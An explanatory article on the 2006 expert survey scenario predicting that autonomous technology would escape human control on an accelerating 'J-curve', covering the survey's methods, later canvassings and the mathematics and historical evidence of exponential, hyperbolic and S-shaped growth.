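# The J-curve of technological change: does autonomous automation speed it up, escape human control or raise living standards?

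## What did the 2006 J-curve prediction say?

A J-curve of technological change is a graph that starts almost flat and then rises ever more steeply, like the letter J. It represents the idea that technology changes faster in each period than in the one before. The idea often comes up in debates about automation because machines that act on their own may both result from accelerating change and cause more of it. Commentators disagree about whether the curve describes real history, whether people can stay in control of technology that develops this way, and whether their lives would get better or worse.

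*The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) asked 742 internet specialists to judge seven scenarios for the year 2020. Janna Quitney Anderson taught at Elon University, and Lee Rainie directed the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group. Respondents could agree or disagree with each scenario and explain their answer in writing. The third scenario, titled "Autonomous technology is a problem", combined these disputes in a single prediction.

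### The five claims

The scenario is only two sentences long, but it contains five separate claims about the world in 2020:

1. People drop out of the work. Intelligent agents and distributed control "cut direct human input so completely out of some key activities", with surveillance, security and tracking systems as the examples.
2. The technology passes "beyond our control".
3. It creates "dangers and dependencies" that people fail to recognise in time.
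4. When people do recognise them, it is "impossible to reverse them".
5. Change keeps accelerating: "We will be on a 'J-curve' of continued acceleration of change."

The first four claims form a chain of cause and effect, but one step does not always lead to the next. A company can remove staff from a process and keep the power to stop it, and a danger can stay hidden for years and still be easy to fix once found. The fifth claim does not depend on the other four, since change could accelerate while people remained fully in charge. Faster change need not be bad, either. Anderson and Rainie quote Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who welcomed both more autonomous agents and a steeper curve because he expected automation to raise living standards.

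The deadline applies to all five claims. Anyone who expected the same events in 2030 or 2050 had a reason to disagree.

### Agents, distributed control and autonomy

An intelligent agent is software that senses its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and adapts, without instructions for each step. Few programs met that standard in 2006. In its chapter on this scenario, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* listed the ordinary "agents" and "bots" of the day, which sorted email by preference, filled in web forms, reported on company stock and tracked competitors' prices. It noted that most of these tools had no artificial intelligence, and it reserved the word "intelligent" for software that could also adapt to its environment and learn, either by trial and error or from examples. A present-day coding agent comes much closer to that standard. When a programmer describes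 a fault, the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

In distributed control, many linked controllers run a system and none of them directs the whole. The standard example is an electricity grid, where each controller measures conditions at its own site and adjusts its own equipment, and the combined adjustments determine how the grid behaves. Pew Research Center also listed traffic signals, refineries and water systems, and described all of these as systems with remote human intervention, so distributed control does not by itself remove people. A more recent example is home batteries and solar panels that respond individually to the state of the grid.

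Autonomous automation selects and carries out its own actions, while people set the goals or handle the exceptions. A traffic light on a fixed timer is automatic but not autonomous, because it doesn't select its actions. A driverless taxi is autonomous because it chooses its route and manoeuvres once the passenger names a destination, though remote staff help when it gets stuck. The bots of 2006 were slightly autonomous. They could work independently towards goals that people had set, and people monitored them and removed them from the network when necessary.

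None of this requires very intelligent software. One anonymous respondent in Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* thought "stupid agents" more likely than intelligent ones, but still expected governments to give them surveillance and security work. The prediction's first claim could come true with quite crude software if enough organisations trusted it.

### Who answered, and how they voted

Anderson and Rainie collected answers online from 30 November 2005 to 4 April 2006. For a first survey some years earlier, they had searched documents from 1990 to 1995 to find about 200 internet experts, then asked them to take part and invite others. 304 people took that survey. The researchers invited all 304 to the new one and again asked them to pass it on. They also approached active members of bodies such as the Internet Society and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and domain names. Other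 respondents came from Pew's email list. More than half of the final group had been online before 1993, and roughly a quarter lived outside North America.

On the autonomous technology scenario, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% did not answer. In round numbers, that is 310 people against 400.

These percentages describe only the 742 people who took part. Anderson and Rainie said they could not compute a margin of error, which estimates how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population it was drawn from. The participants were not a random sample, because the organisers chose some of the invitees, those invitees chose others, and each person decided whether to reply. The result cannot show what internet experts in general believed in 2006, let alone what was likely to happen.

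### Why the vote does not settle the claims

The organisers wanted written arguments rather than a measure of belief in each claim. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* explains in its introduction that they had tried to pack several ideas into every scenario, and that respondents sometimes agreed with most of a scenario but not all of it. Rainie also told the website InternetNews, in the article *Internet Visionaries*, that the purpose was "to stimulate conversation, not end conversation".

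The 2006 scenario worked well as a way of starting an argument, but it was flawed as a measurement because it asked for one answer to five separate matters. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, lists the "double-barreled" question, which combines just two, as a wording problem.

The 42% total doesn't show how many respondents accepted each claim in the scenario. If 84% accepted each of the five claims, views on each claim were independent, and people agreed with the scenario only if they accepted all five, about 42% would have agreed (0.84⁵), which matches the actual result. Large majorities could therefore have accepted every claim even though a majority did not agree with the scenario as a whole. If people instead agreed whenever they accepted most of the scenario, the 42% might include hardly anyone who thought the dangers would be irreversible. Neither case is likely to be accurate,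 because people's views on related claims tend to be correlated, but the published figures don't rule out either.

Both habits of answering seem to have been common. Anderson and Rainie reported that many people accepted one part of a scenario and rejected another, so that the recorded vote was often a qualified "agree" or "disagree". The anonymous replies that Elon University published contain objections to each of the five claims, and they come from people with quite different views:

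| Claim | A reply that disputes it |
|---|---|
| People drop out of the work | People will be reluctant to take human thinking out of the monitoring of human behaviour, which is hard to reduce to algorithms |
| The technology passes beyond control | Agents will control most of certain key activities without being "out of control", and the J-curve began some time ago |
| People fail to recognise the dangers | People will see this happening and act against it |
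| Nobody can reverse them | Problems are already appearing, but competition between suppliers and resistance from institutions will allow people to correct them |
| Change keeps accelerating | Change will come in erratic ups and downs |

Another respondent believed that everything except "the J-curve stuff" had already happened, and one complained of "too many different thoughts". Elon published only a selection of the replies, so the missing totals cannot be found by counting them.

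The word "our" was also ambiguous. One respondent was ready to agree if the scenario meant technology beyond the control of most individuals. Several others expected governments, large companies or a small elite to keep firm control of automated systems, and this worried them. They had no good way to express that concern in a vote on whether technology would escape "our control".

In the overview of Elon University's *The 2006 Survey*, the organisers summarised the result as 54% saying that autonomous networked technology would not move beyond human control by 2020. This treats a vote on the whole statement as a vote on its second claim. Some of the 54% may have objected only to the date or to the word "impossible".

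### Engineers and social analysts

The written answers are more informative than the vote, and they differ somewhat by profession. According to Pew Research Center, many engineers and computer scientists disagreed with the scenario, often because of the phrase "impossible to reverse". Many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers thought some of its points deserved serious discussion. The researchers did not quantify this difference, and readers cannot easily do so themselves because 29% of respondents gave their main area of interest as "other" or gave none.

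The engineers mostly argued that because people build these systems, people can regulate or repair them. David Clark of MIT expected agents and automated control everywhere, and expected society to manage them. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, noted that people could unplug the machines. Thomas Narten worked at IBM and with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. He foresaw new dangers and dependencies, as with any far-reaching technology, but doubted that anyone would manage to automate these activities completely. He therefore accepted part of the third claim and rejected the first.

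The social analysts paid more attention to what organisations do with a system once they have it. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, wrote that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was the airline agent who cannot help a passenger because "the computer won't allow it". Somebody had decided to program the computer that way, which left the agent with no override. Gwynne Kostin, who worked on web communications at the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled a proposal during Hurricane Katrina for an emergency deployment data standard, when the affected area had no electricity or internet access.

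Much of the disagreement seems to come from different meanings of control, so Baker and Estabrook can both be right about the same airline. For Baker it was enough that somebody could intervene, while Estabrook asked whether the person on the spot still had the authority to do so.

Respondents' professions did not reliably predict their views, however. Robert Kraut, who studied human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed the danger, arguing that earlier automation, such as that of telephone operators' work, had not produced it. Elle Tracy, a consultant, agreed with the scenario because of her experience in the technology industry, where she had seen programmers put pride in their code ahead of testing and practical checks. Rainie told InternetNews that some of the most pessimistic respondents were among the most accomplished technologists.

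### The questions of 2023 and 2026

Pew and Elon canvassed experts together until 2023, and Elon has continued alone since then. At the end of 2020, the original deadline year, Elon's researchers reviewed eight of their old forecasts. Elon University's *Survey XI 2020 + Analysis* lists five of the topics, which do not include autonomous technology.

In *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), the organisers returned to the subject of control, asking experts whether, by 2035, designers would build smart machines, bots and AI systems so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 experts who responded in the summer of 2022, 56% expected that designers would not do this and 44% that they would. The organisers had sent more than 10,000 invitations and received roughly one response for every twenty. Their notes on method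 describe the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that designers will allow this control, which mixes a forecast with a wish.

This was a much milder proposition than the one from 2006. A product can be awkward to control, or a system badly designed, without being uncontrollable or irreversible. Many of those who gave the pessimistic answer were also thinking of something other than runaway machines. One of their most common arguments was that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give individuals more control. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University described the issue as "which humans are in control".

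The latest canvassing, of 386 experts, ran from 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reported that 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. It also reported that 56% expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

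The question wording and full results are in *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, published by Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which runs the series. The 56% consists of 19% who chose "nearly all" and 37% who chose "most". They were describing the period they had picked in the previous question, which for some was longer than ten years. The question's three verbs also cover very different things, since a film recommendation influences a decision and an automatic loan refusal makes one. Respondents did not equate a large role for AI with harm: 31% thought most people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with it, 32% thought the reverse, and 33% expected an even balance. In their essays, though, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency.

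The 42% of 2006 and the two later figures of 56% do not show that experts have grown more afraid of losing control, because the three questions were worded differently and asked in different contexts. Pew Research Center advises researchers who want to measure change to keep the same wording and a similar context. Even small alterations can matter. GovAI's *Trend across time* compares American attitudes to workplace automation with results from 2003 and finds that agreement with one statement had fallen by 12 percentage points. It gives two possible causes other than a change in opinion. The researchers had replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI", and they had moved the survey from the telephone to the internet.

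Choosing a different question would also change the apparent trend. Elon University's *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study* reports that 63% of respondents in the 2018 canvassing predicted that most people would be mostly better off in 2030. Placed between the other results, that figure would look like a brief rise in optimism.

Even with identical wording, the surveys would be hard to compare because the group surveyed also changed. Of the more than 4,000 experts invited directly to the 2026 canvassing, 2,000 had joined the database only in the second half of 2025. People also chose whether to respond to each survey, so a shift in the results might reflect who chose to answer.

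There are no numbers to compare on the fifth claim, because neither the 2023 nor the 2026 question mentioned a J-curve or asked whether change was accelerating. The 2006 respondents also had no definition of the curve beyond the words "continued acceleration of change".

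## What shape is a J-curve?

Several kinds of growth look like a J on a graph, including exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the first half of an S-curve. They can look similar for years before they diverge. Exponential growth keeps doubling at regular intervals, hyperbolic growth increases without limit as it approaches a fixed date, and an S-curve levels off. Economists use "productivity J-curve" to mean a dip in measured productivity while firms reorganise around a new technology, followed by a rise.

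### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers both. Let x be the level of technology, however one measures it, and t the time in years:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which x rises. The positive constant a scales that speed, and b sets how strongly growth depends on the level of x. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b, so each doubling of x multiplies the growth rate by 2^b.

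If b = 0, the growth rate is always a, and growth is exponential. From a starting level x0, x grows as x = x0·e^(at). Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/a years. Growth never stops, but x is finite on every date.

If b is greater than 0, the growth rate rises with x, and growth is hyperbolic. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, a set of teaching exercises, solve the equation by moving x to one side and t to the other and integrating both. The result is:

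x = 1/[a·b·(T − t)]^(1/b), where T = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and x grows without limit. At T itself, x has no value. X can grow this way in a finite time because its doubling times add up to a finite total. With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and all the doublings after the first fit into ten more years.

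The growth rate might depend on the level because people learn from each other. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot reasoned this way in *Doomsday* (1960), which applied the hyperbolic equation to world population. Roodman explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that exponential growth requires no contact within a population. If two isolated towns each grow by 2% a year, their combined population also grows by 2%. But people copy each other's inventions, and a larger population has more inventors, so its growth rate may rise with its size. Competition for limited resources has the opposite effect.

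However, a rising growth rate does not always produce an explosion. Suppose successive doublings took ten years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½ years. Each would be quicker than the last, but the total time would grow without limit, so x would never become infinite. Growth would be roughly double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Roodman notes that the economist Ronald Lee's model of population and technology has solutions of this kind.

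### The S-curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling L:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L)

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the logistic curve starts out like an exponential. When x is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost dx/dt = k·x. As x rises, the bracket shrinks and lowers the percentage growth rate. The amount added each year still increases until x reaches half the ceiling, at the inflection point, and then falls. Forecasters use such curves for epidemics and for the spread of new products, where growth feeds on itself until few people remain to infect or persuade.

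### Three curves from the same starting point

In the following example, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years. The hyperbola is 20/(20 − t), with a = 0.05 and b = 1. The logistic has a ceiling of 100, and its constant k equals the exponential's growth rate.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
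| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 17.5 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.29 |
| 20 | 4 | no value | 3.88 |
| 30 | 8 | – | 7.5 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

For the first ten years, the three curves differ by at most about 6%, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. The hyperbola starts with the lowest growth rate, 5% a year against about 7% for the others, but it is clearly ahead by year 15, and at year 20 it is undefined. The exponential and the logistic are still close in year 30, but by year 100 the exponential is more than eleven times as high.

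### Why early data cannot settle the shape

With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic would reach 7.9 in year 30, compared with 8 for the exponential. An observer with thirty years of data would need measurements accurate to within 1% to notice a ceiling, let alone estimate it.

Sandberg and colleagues show that this problem affects S-curves in general. Early data contain much information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling. Some S-curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements below that level could not reveal where the ceiling is. They also simulated an epidemic under two sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

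People who fit an S-curve to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have continued to predict an imminent peak since then, but production has kept increasing. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound in most cases, and relying on knowledge of the underlying process where possible.

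A current dispute about AI shows how hard it is to tell exponential growth from an S-curve. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task that a system completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. In 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found an inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. But they wrote that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

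There are good reasons to doubt that date. The inflection point falls only five months before the newest model in the data, from November 2025, and S-curve fits tend to put it near the end of a series whether or not growth is slowing. The S-curve did match the horizons more closely than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Later results also count against a turn in mid-2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR kept adding models until May 2026 and that its plot shows an exponential increase. An inflection point could still come later.

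Ge and colleagues' more durable point is that exponential growth can arise from successive S-curves. They treat the ability of an AI system as the product of separate components, such as a base model and the reasoning skills that developers add to it, and give each component its own S-curve. As one component levels off, another starts to climb, so the product keeps rising steeply until the last component matures, and then it levels off too. If this is right, decades of nearly exponential growth could depend on a series of separate inventions. Forecasting the next decade would then require judging whether another invention is coming, which can't be inferred from the curve.

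### An exponential has no elbow

An exponential has no elbow, or point at which slow change becomes fast, although people often describe a J-curve as having one. On a 100-year chart of the example, the curve looks flat until about year 60, when it reaches 64, a sixteenth of its final height. On a 50-year chart, it seems to take off around year 10, when it reaches 2, again a sixteenth of its final height. The apparent bend is always about four doublings before the right-hand edge, so it moves whenever someone extends the chart. An exponential charted up to the present day will therefore seem to have taken off recently.

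A logarithmic vertical axis removes the illusion because it gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On this axis, an exponential is a straight line, a hyperbola still curves upwards, and a logistic starts straight and then flattens.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, plots the same estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE in three ways. With ordinary axes, they look like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis, they still curve upwards, so growth has not been exponential over the whole period. When the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the years remaining until 2047, the points lie close to a straight line, as points on a hyperbola with T = 2047 would.

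### Limits before infinity

No measurable quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola can describe only part of any real process. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette interpret the date T as a sign that the system will begin to behave in a qualitatively different way. They expect growth to depart smoothly from the curve before that date.

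Roodman considers possible causes of the departure. The equation assumes that people reinvest and innovate in infinitely many, infinitely small steps, while real investments and inventions take time. Accounting for this removes the infinity, though output could still become enormous. People may also change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances change. Finally, the supply of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what an economy can produce. In one of Roodman's simulations, output began to explode, but economic activity used up the natural resources and output fell to zero. A J-curve can therefore end in a collapse as well as in a plateau.

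World population no longer follows the hyperbola extrapolated in 1960, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), that extrapolation was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population fell behind it only around 1993. But Roodman notes that the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year. On a hyperbola the growth rate must keep rising, so growth rates can reveal a departure from the curve before totals clearly do, in this case about 25 years before.

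### What "continued acceleration of change" can mean

The 2006 scenario predicted a "continued acceleration of change", and people can easily confuse three different statements about change:

- Change is fast. Technology improves a great deal every year, but the improvement need not be greater than the year before. A steep straight line fits this description.
- Change grows by a constant percentage. The exponential in the example adds 1 in its first decade, 2 in its second and 4 in its third. The amounts accelerate, but the percentage stays the same.
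- The percentage itself rises. Each doubling takes less time than the last, as in a hyperbola or a double exponential.

Fast change alone does not fit the scenario's wording, which requires acceleration. The other two statements both fit, depending on whether "change" means the amount added or the percentage. If it means the amount, weaker growth also qualifies. With b = −0.5 in the growth equation, percentage growth falls as x rises, but the amount added each year still increases. A logistic curve also qualifies until its inflection point, although its percentage growth falls from the start. One respondent in 2006 could therefore have accepted the claim while expecting percentage growth to decline, and another could have rejected it as a prediction of runaway growth.

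To support the stronger reading, a series must contain several doublings, each taking less time than the last. A single switch from slow to faster exponential growth would not be enough, because the percentage growth rate would rise once and then stay constant.

Whether change accelerates also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the systems. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also scored each system's ability in a unit other than minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the logarithms of the original time horizons, so progress that is exponential when measured in minutes is close to linear when measured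 by the ability scores.

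## Has technological change followed a J-curve?

Some measures of technology have followed a J-curve for long periods, but few have kept accelerating in percentage terms up to the present. The pattern differs among computing power, lists of great inventions, world population, economic output, research results and AI performance. Whether the older records show a J-curve also depends on how much one trusts the data.

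### Computing and the law of accelerating returns

The inventor Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known case for acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so better tools speed up further improvement. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and expected the twenty-first century to contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling exactly every ten years would give closer to 15,000 years, but he thought the doubling time was shrinking. Like the 2006 scenario, his essay linked acceleration to a loss of control, as he expected progress to become so fast that it would "literally get out of our control".

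Kurzweil's strongest evidence was the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic axis, the points curved upwards. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Growth was therefore faster than exponential for most of a century and through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but expected a new one to take over whenever the old one reached its limits.

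Kurzweil explained the pattern with a simple model. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, so:

dW/dt = c·W

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then added that total spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially. More spending means more computers at work on the next design:

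dW/dt = c·N·W

The percentage growth rate is now c·N, which rises with spending, so growth is double exponential. All the extra acceleration comes from N. Spending on computing can outgrow the rest of the economy for decades, but not for ever, because it would eventually use up all income.

Kurzweil also used the model to forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022 at $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought nearly 400 times less than he predicted. The card is faster at the simpler arithmetic that neural networks can use, but it still falls short of the forecast. Computing power per dollar doubled roughly every 19 months between the 2000 level of Kurzweil's fitted curve and the card's launch. That is still very fast growth,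 but the doubling time appears to have lengthened since 2000 instead of shrinking further.

### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil claimed more broadly that major steps in the history of life and technology come closer and closer together. The first cells took billions of years to develop, early tools such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by 1000 CE a fundamental change took only a century or two. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted these milestones on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the gap before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

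Washington Monthly's review *The Singularity* (2005) pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. The review extended the line to the previous month, which implied that inventions as important as the telephone or the computer should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on such a chart is invalid, because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. For forecasts, he recommended an ordinary time axis, which he had used in another chart to show how quickly people adopted television, telephones and mobile phones.

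Kurzweil was right about the axis, but his reply means that the milestone chart has no value as a forecast, and its value as history is also doubtful. On such a line, the gap between events is roughly a fixed fraction of the time since they happened, and human memory could produce the same pattern. People can name many turning points from the past century but only a few from the ten thousand years before it. A historian with the same bias in 1900 would have listed milestones that crowded together around 1900.

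Most of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, who had collected 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the internet. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, listed the weaknesses of this collection. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also considered whether the acceleration was an illusion of memory, noting that an acquaintance had recently told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet.

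Modis's method of converting dates into amounts of change is another problem. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumed that all milestones are equally important. The change is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next milestone, so it doubles by definition whenever that time halves. The measure contains no information beyond the dates, and a different choice of events would produce a different rate of acceleration.

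Modis nevertheless used the data to argue against Kurzweil. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the slope of an S-curve to the amounts of change. Both curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one arriving every six days by 2022. The bell-shaped curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. About a decade later, Modis observed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones forecast by the exponential had appeared.

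Neither forecast now looks accurate by Modis's own count. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list of 14 milestones in human history. The last is AI, dated to 2023, which is 14 years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve predicted. He concludes that the acceleration is near its peak and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, though he describes the method as heuristic. But the last four gaps between milestones on the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They have not started to lengthen, so the slowdown appears only in the curve's projection of the future.

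S-curve forecasts have failed elsewhere too. In 2012 Modis argued that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would rise at most eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion, about 18 times as many.

### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's from a similar kind of evidence. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, selected the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages, and divided the number each year by world population. This rate rose until 1873 and then fell throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. Patents granted to US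 residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916.

Huebner inferred that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which new inventions would cost more than they were worth. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. These percentages come from extending a bell curve into the future, so they share the weakness of other early estimates of a ceiling. He also proposed an alternative explanation, that the human brain rather than technology was near its limit. In that case, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence might reverse the decline.

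Whether innovation appears to have slowed depends on whether it is counted per person or in total. Huebner's fitted curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 and only 6 in 2000. Multiplied by world population, this becomes about 22 events a year in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000. There was more innovation in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but population grew faster. The total is the better measure of how quickly the world is changing, while the rate per person is the better measure of how hard it is to invent something.

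The dip in the total after 1980 deserves little weight because it comes from the fitted curve rather than a direct count. Historians also need time to recognise which recent inventions were important, so lists like Huebner's may understate recent innovation. Short lists of world-changing events, by contrast, probably overstate it.

Critics have questioned both of Huebner's series. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, changes in patent law make the patent figures hard to interpret. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, also noted that US patents per head fell by half between 1915 and 1985 but had recovered to 75% of their peak by 1999. The list of events has somewhat more support. The Adam Smith Institute cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley, who found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures compiled by the political scientist Charles Murray.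 However, two lists can agree closely because their compilers share the same idea of what counts as important.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Arthur, 2005) reported futurist John Smart's proposal that innovation was becoming harder to see because machines were taking it over from people. Modern products do contain many small improvements that history books don't record. But invisible innovation can't serve as evidence of acceleration unless it shows up elsewhere, such as in output or productivity.

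### The long record of population and output

Measuring technological change by population or economic output avoids having to decide which inventions matter. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that larger populations have more inventors and that, before modern times, better technology allowed more people to survive. Population growth should then be hyperbolic, meaning that its rate rises as the population gets larger. Kremer found that this pattern fit most of the period since one million BCE, until growth slowed in recent decades.

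He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the connected continents of Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans re-established contact, and the smallest the least. The regions did rank in that order. This test needs only the relative sizes of the regions, so errors in ancient population counts matter less. But with so few regions, other differences, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, might also explain the result.

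World output has a similar history, but economists disagree about whether its growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted three exponentials to two million years of estimated output, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. On this view, the growth rate is steady most of the time and has jumped only twice. Hanson tentatively suggested that a third jump might follow within a century. Roodman's single hyperbola implies instead that the growth rate should always be rising.

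Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the older data are too weak to distinguish between these accounts. Scholars have no censuses for most of the world before modern times, and many ancient figures are little more than guesses. Without those figures, much of the evidence for a smooth hyperbola disappears, leaving one large, well-documented jump in growth around the industrial revolution.

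A formula can fit its own data closely even when those data are far from certain. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola fitted to 24 estimates of world population, with a typical error of only 7%. Their formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but Modis puts the population at that time at about 150 million.

Garfinkel's criticism applies mainly to the period before about 1500. It does not affect the finding that growth in the past two centuries has been far faster than in any earlier period of similar length, but it weakens any forecast that treats the acceleration as a regular process going back thousands of years.

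### A test with a date

The 1960 hyperbola is a useful test because it made an exact prediction for a quantity that governments count well. For N people in year t, the formula is:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date of November 2026 an uncertainty of about five and a half years either way. They were confident because the prediction seemed to have improved over time. They calculated that, with the data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have found the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the population would literally become infinite. He used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

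The formula also implies that each year's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The table below compares both of the formula's results with rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate from the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
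| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The growth rate required by the formula overtook the actual one in about the mid-1970s, but the population's accumulated lead over the formula lasted until the 1990s. The population was therefore still ahead in 1987, when the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still slightly ahead in 1994, about halfway between the original paper and its doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

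This delay explains why people date the equation's failure so differently. SSC Podcast (2019) places it in 1960, close to the peak in the growth rate. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that plots the totals, places it around 2000. By 2020 the equation was too high by a factor of more than three, and for the start of 2025 it gives about 96 billion people.

According to the blog post, the formula failed because it sets no limit on resources. A shortage of food or land would have slowed population growth by raising death rates, but death rates fell in most of the world and people had fewer children. Modis has a better explanation, that people had fewer children because rising living standards gave them other things they preferred to do. Only China, with about a fifth of the world's population, limited births nationwide by law.

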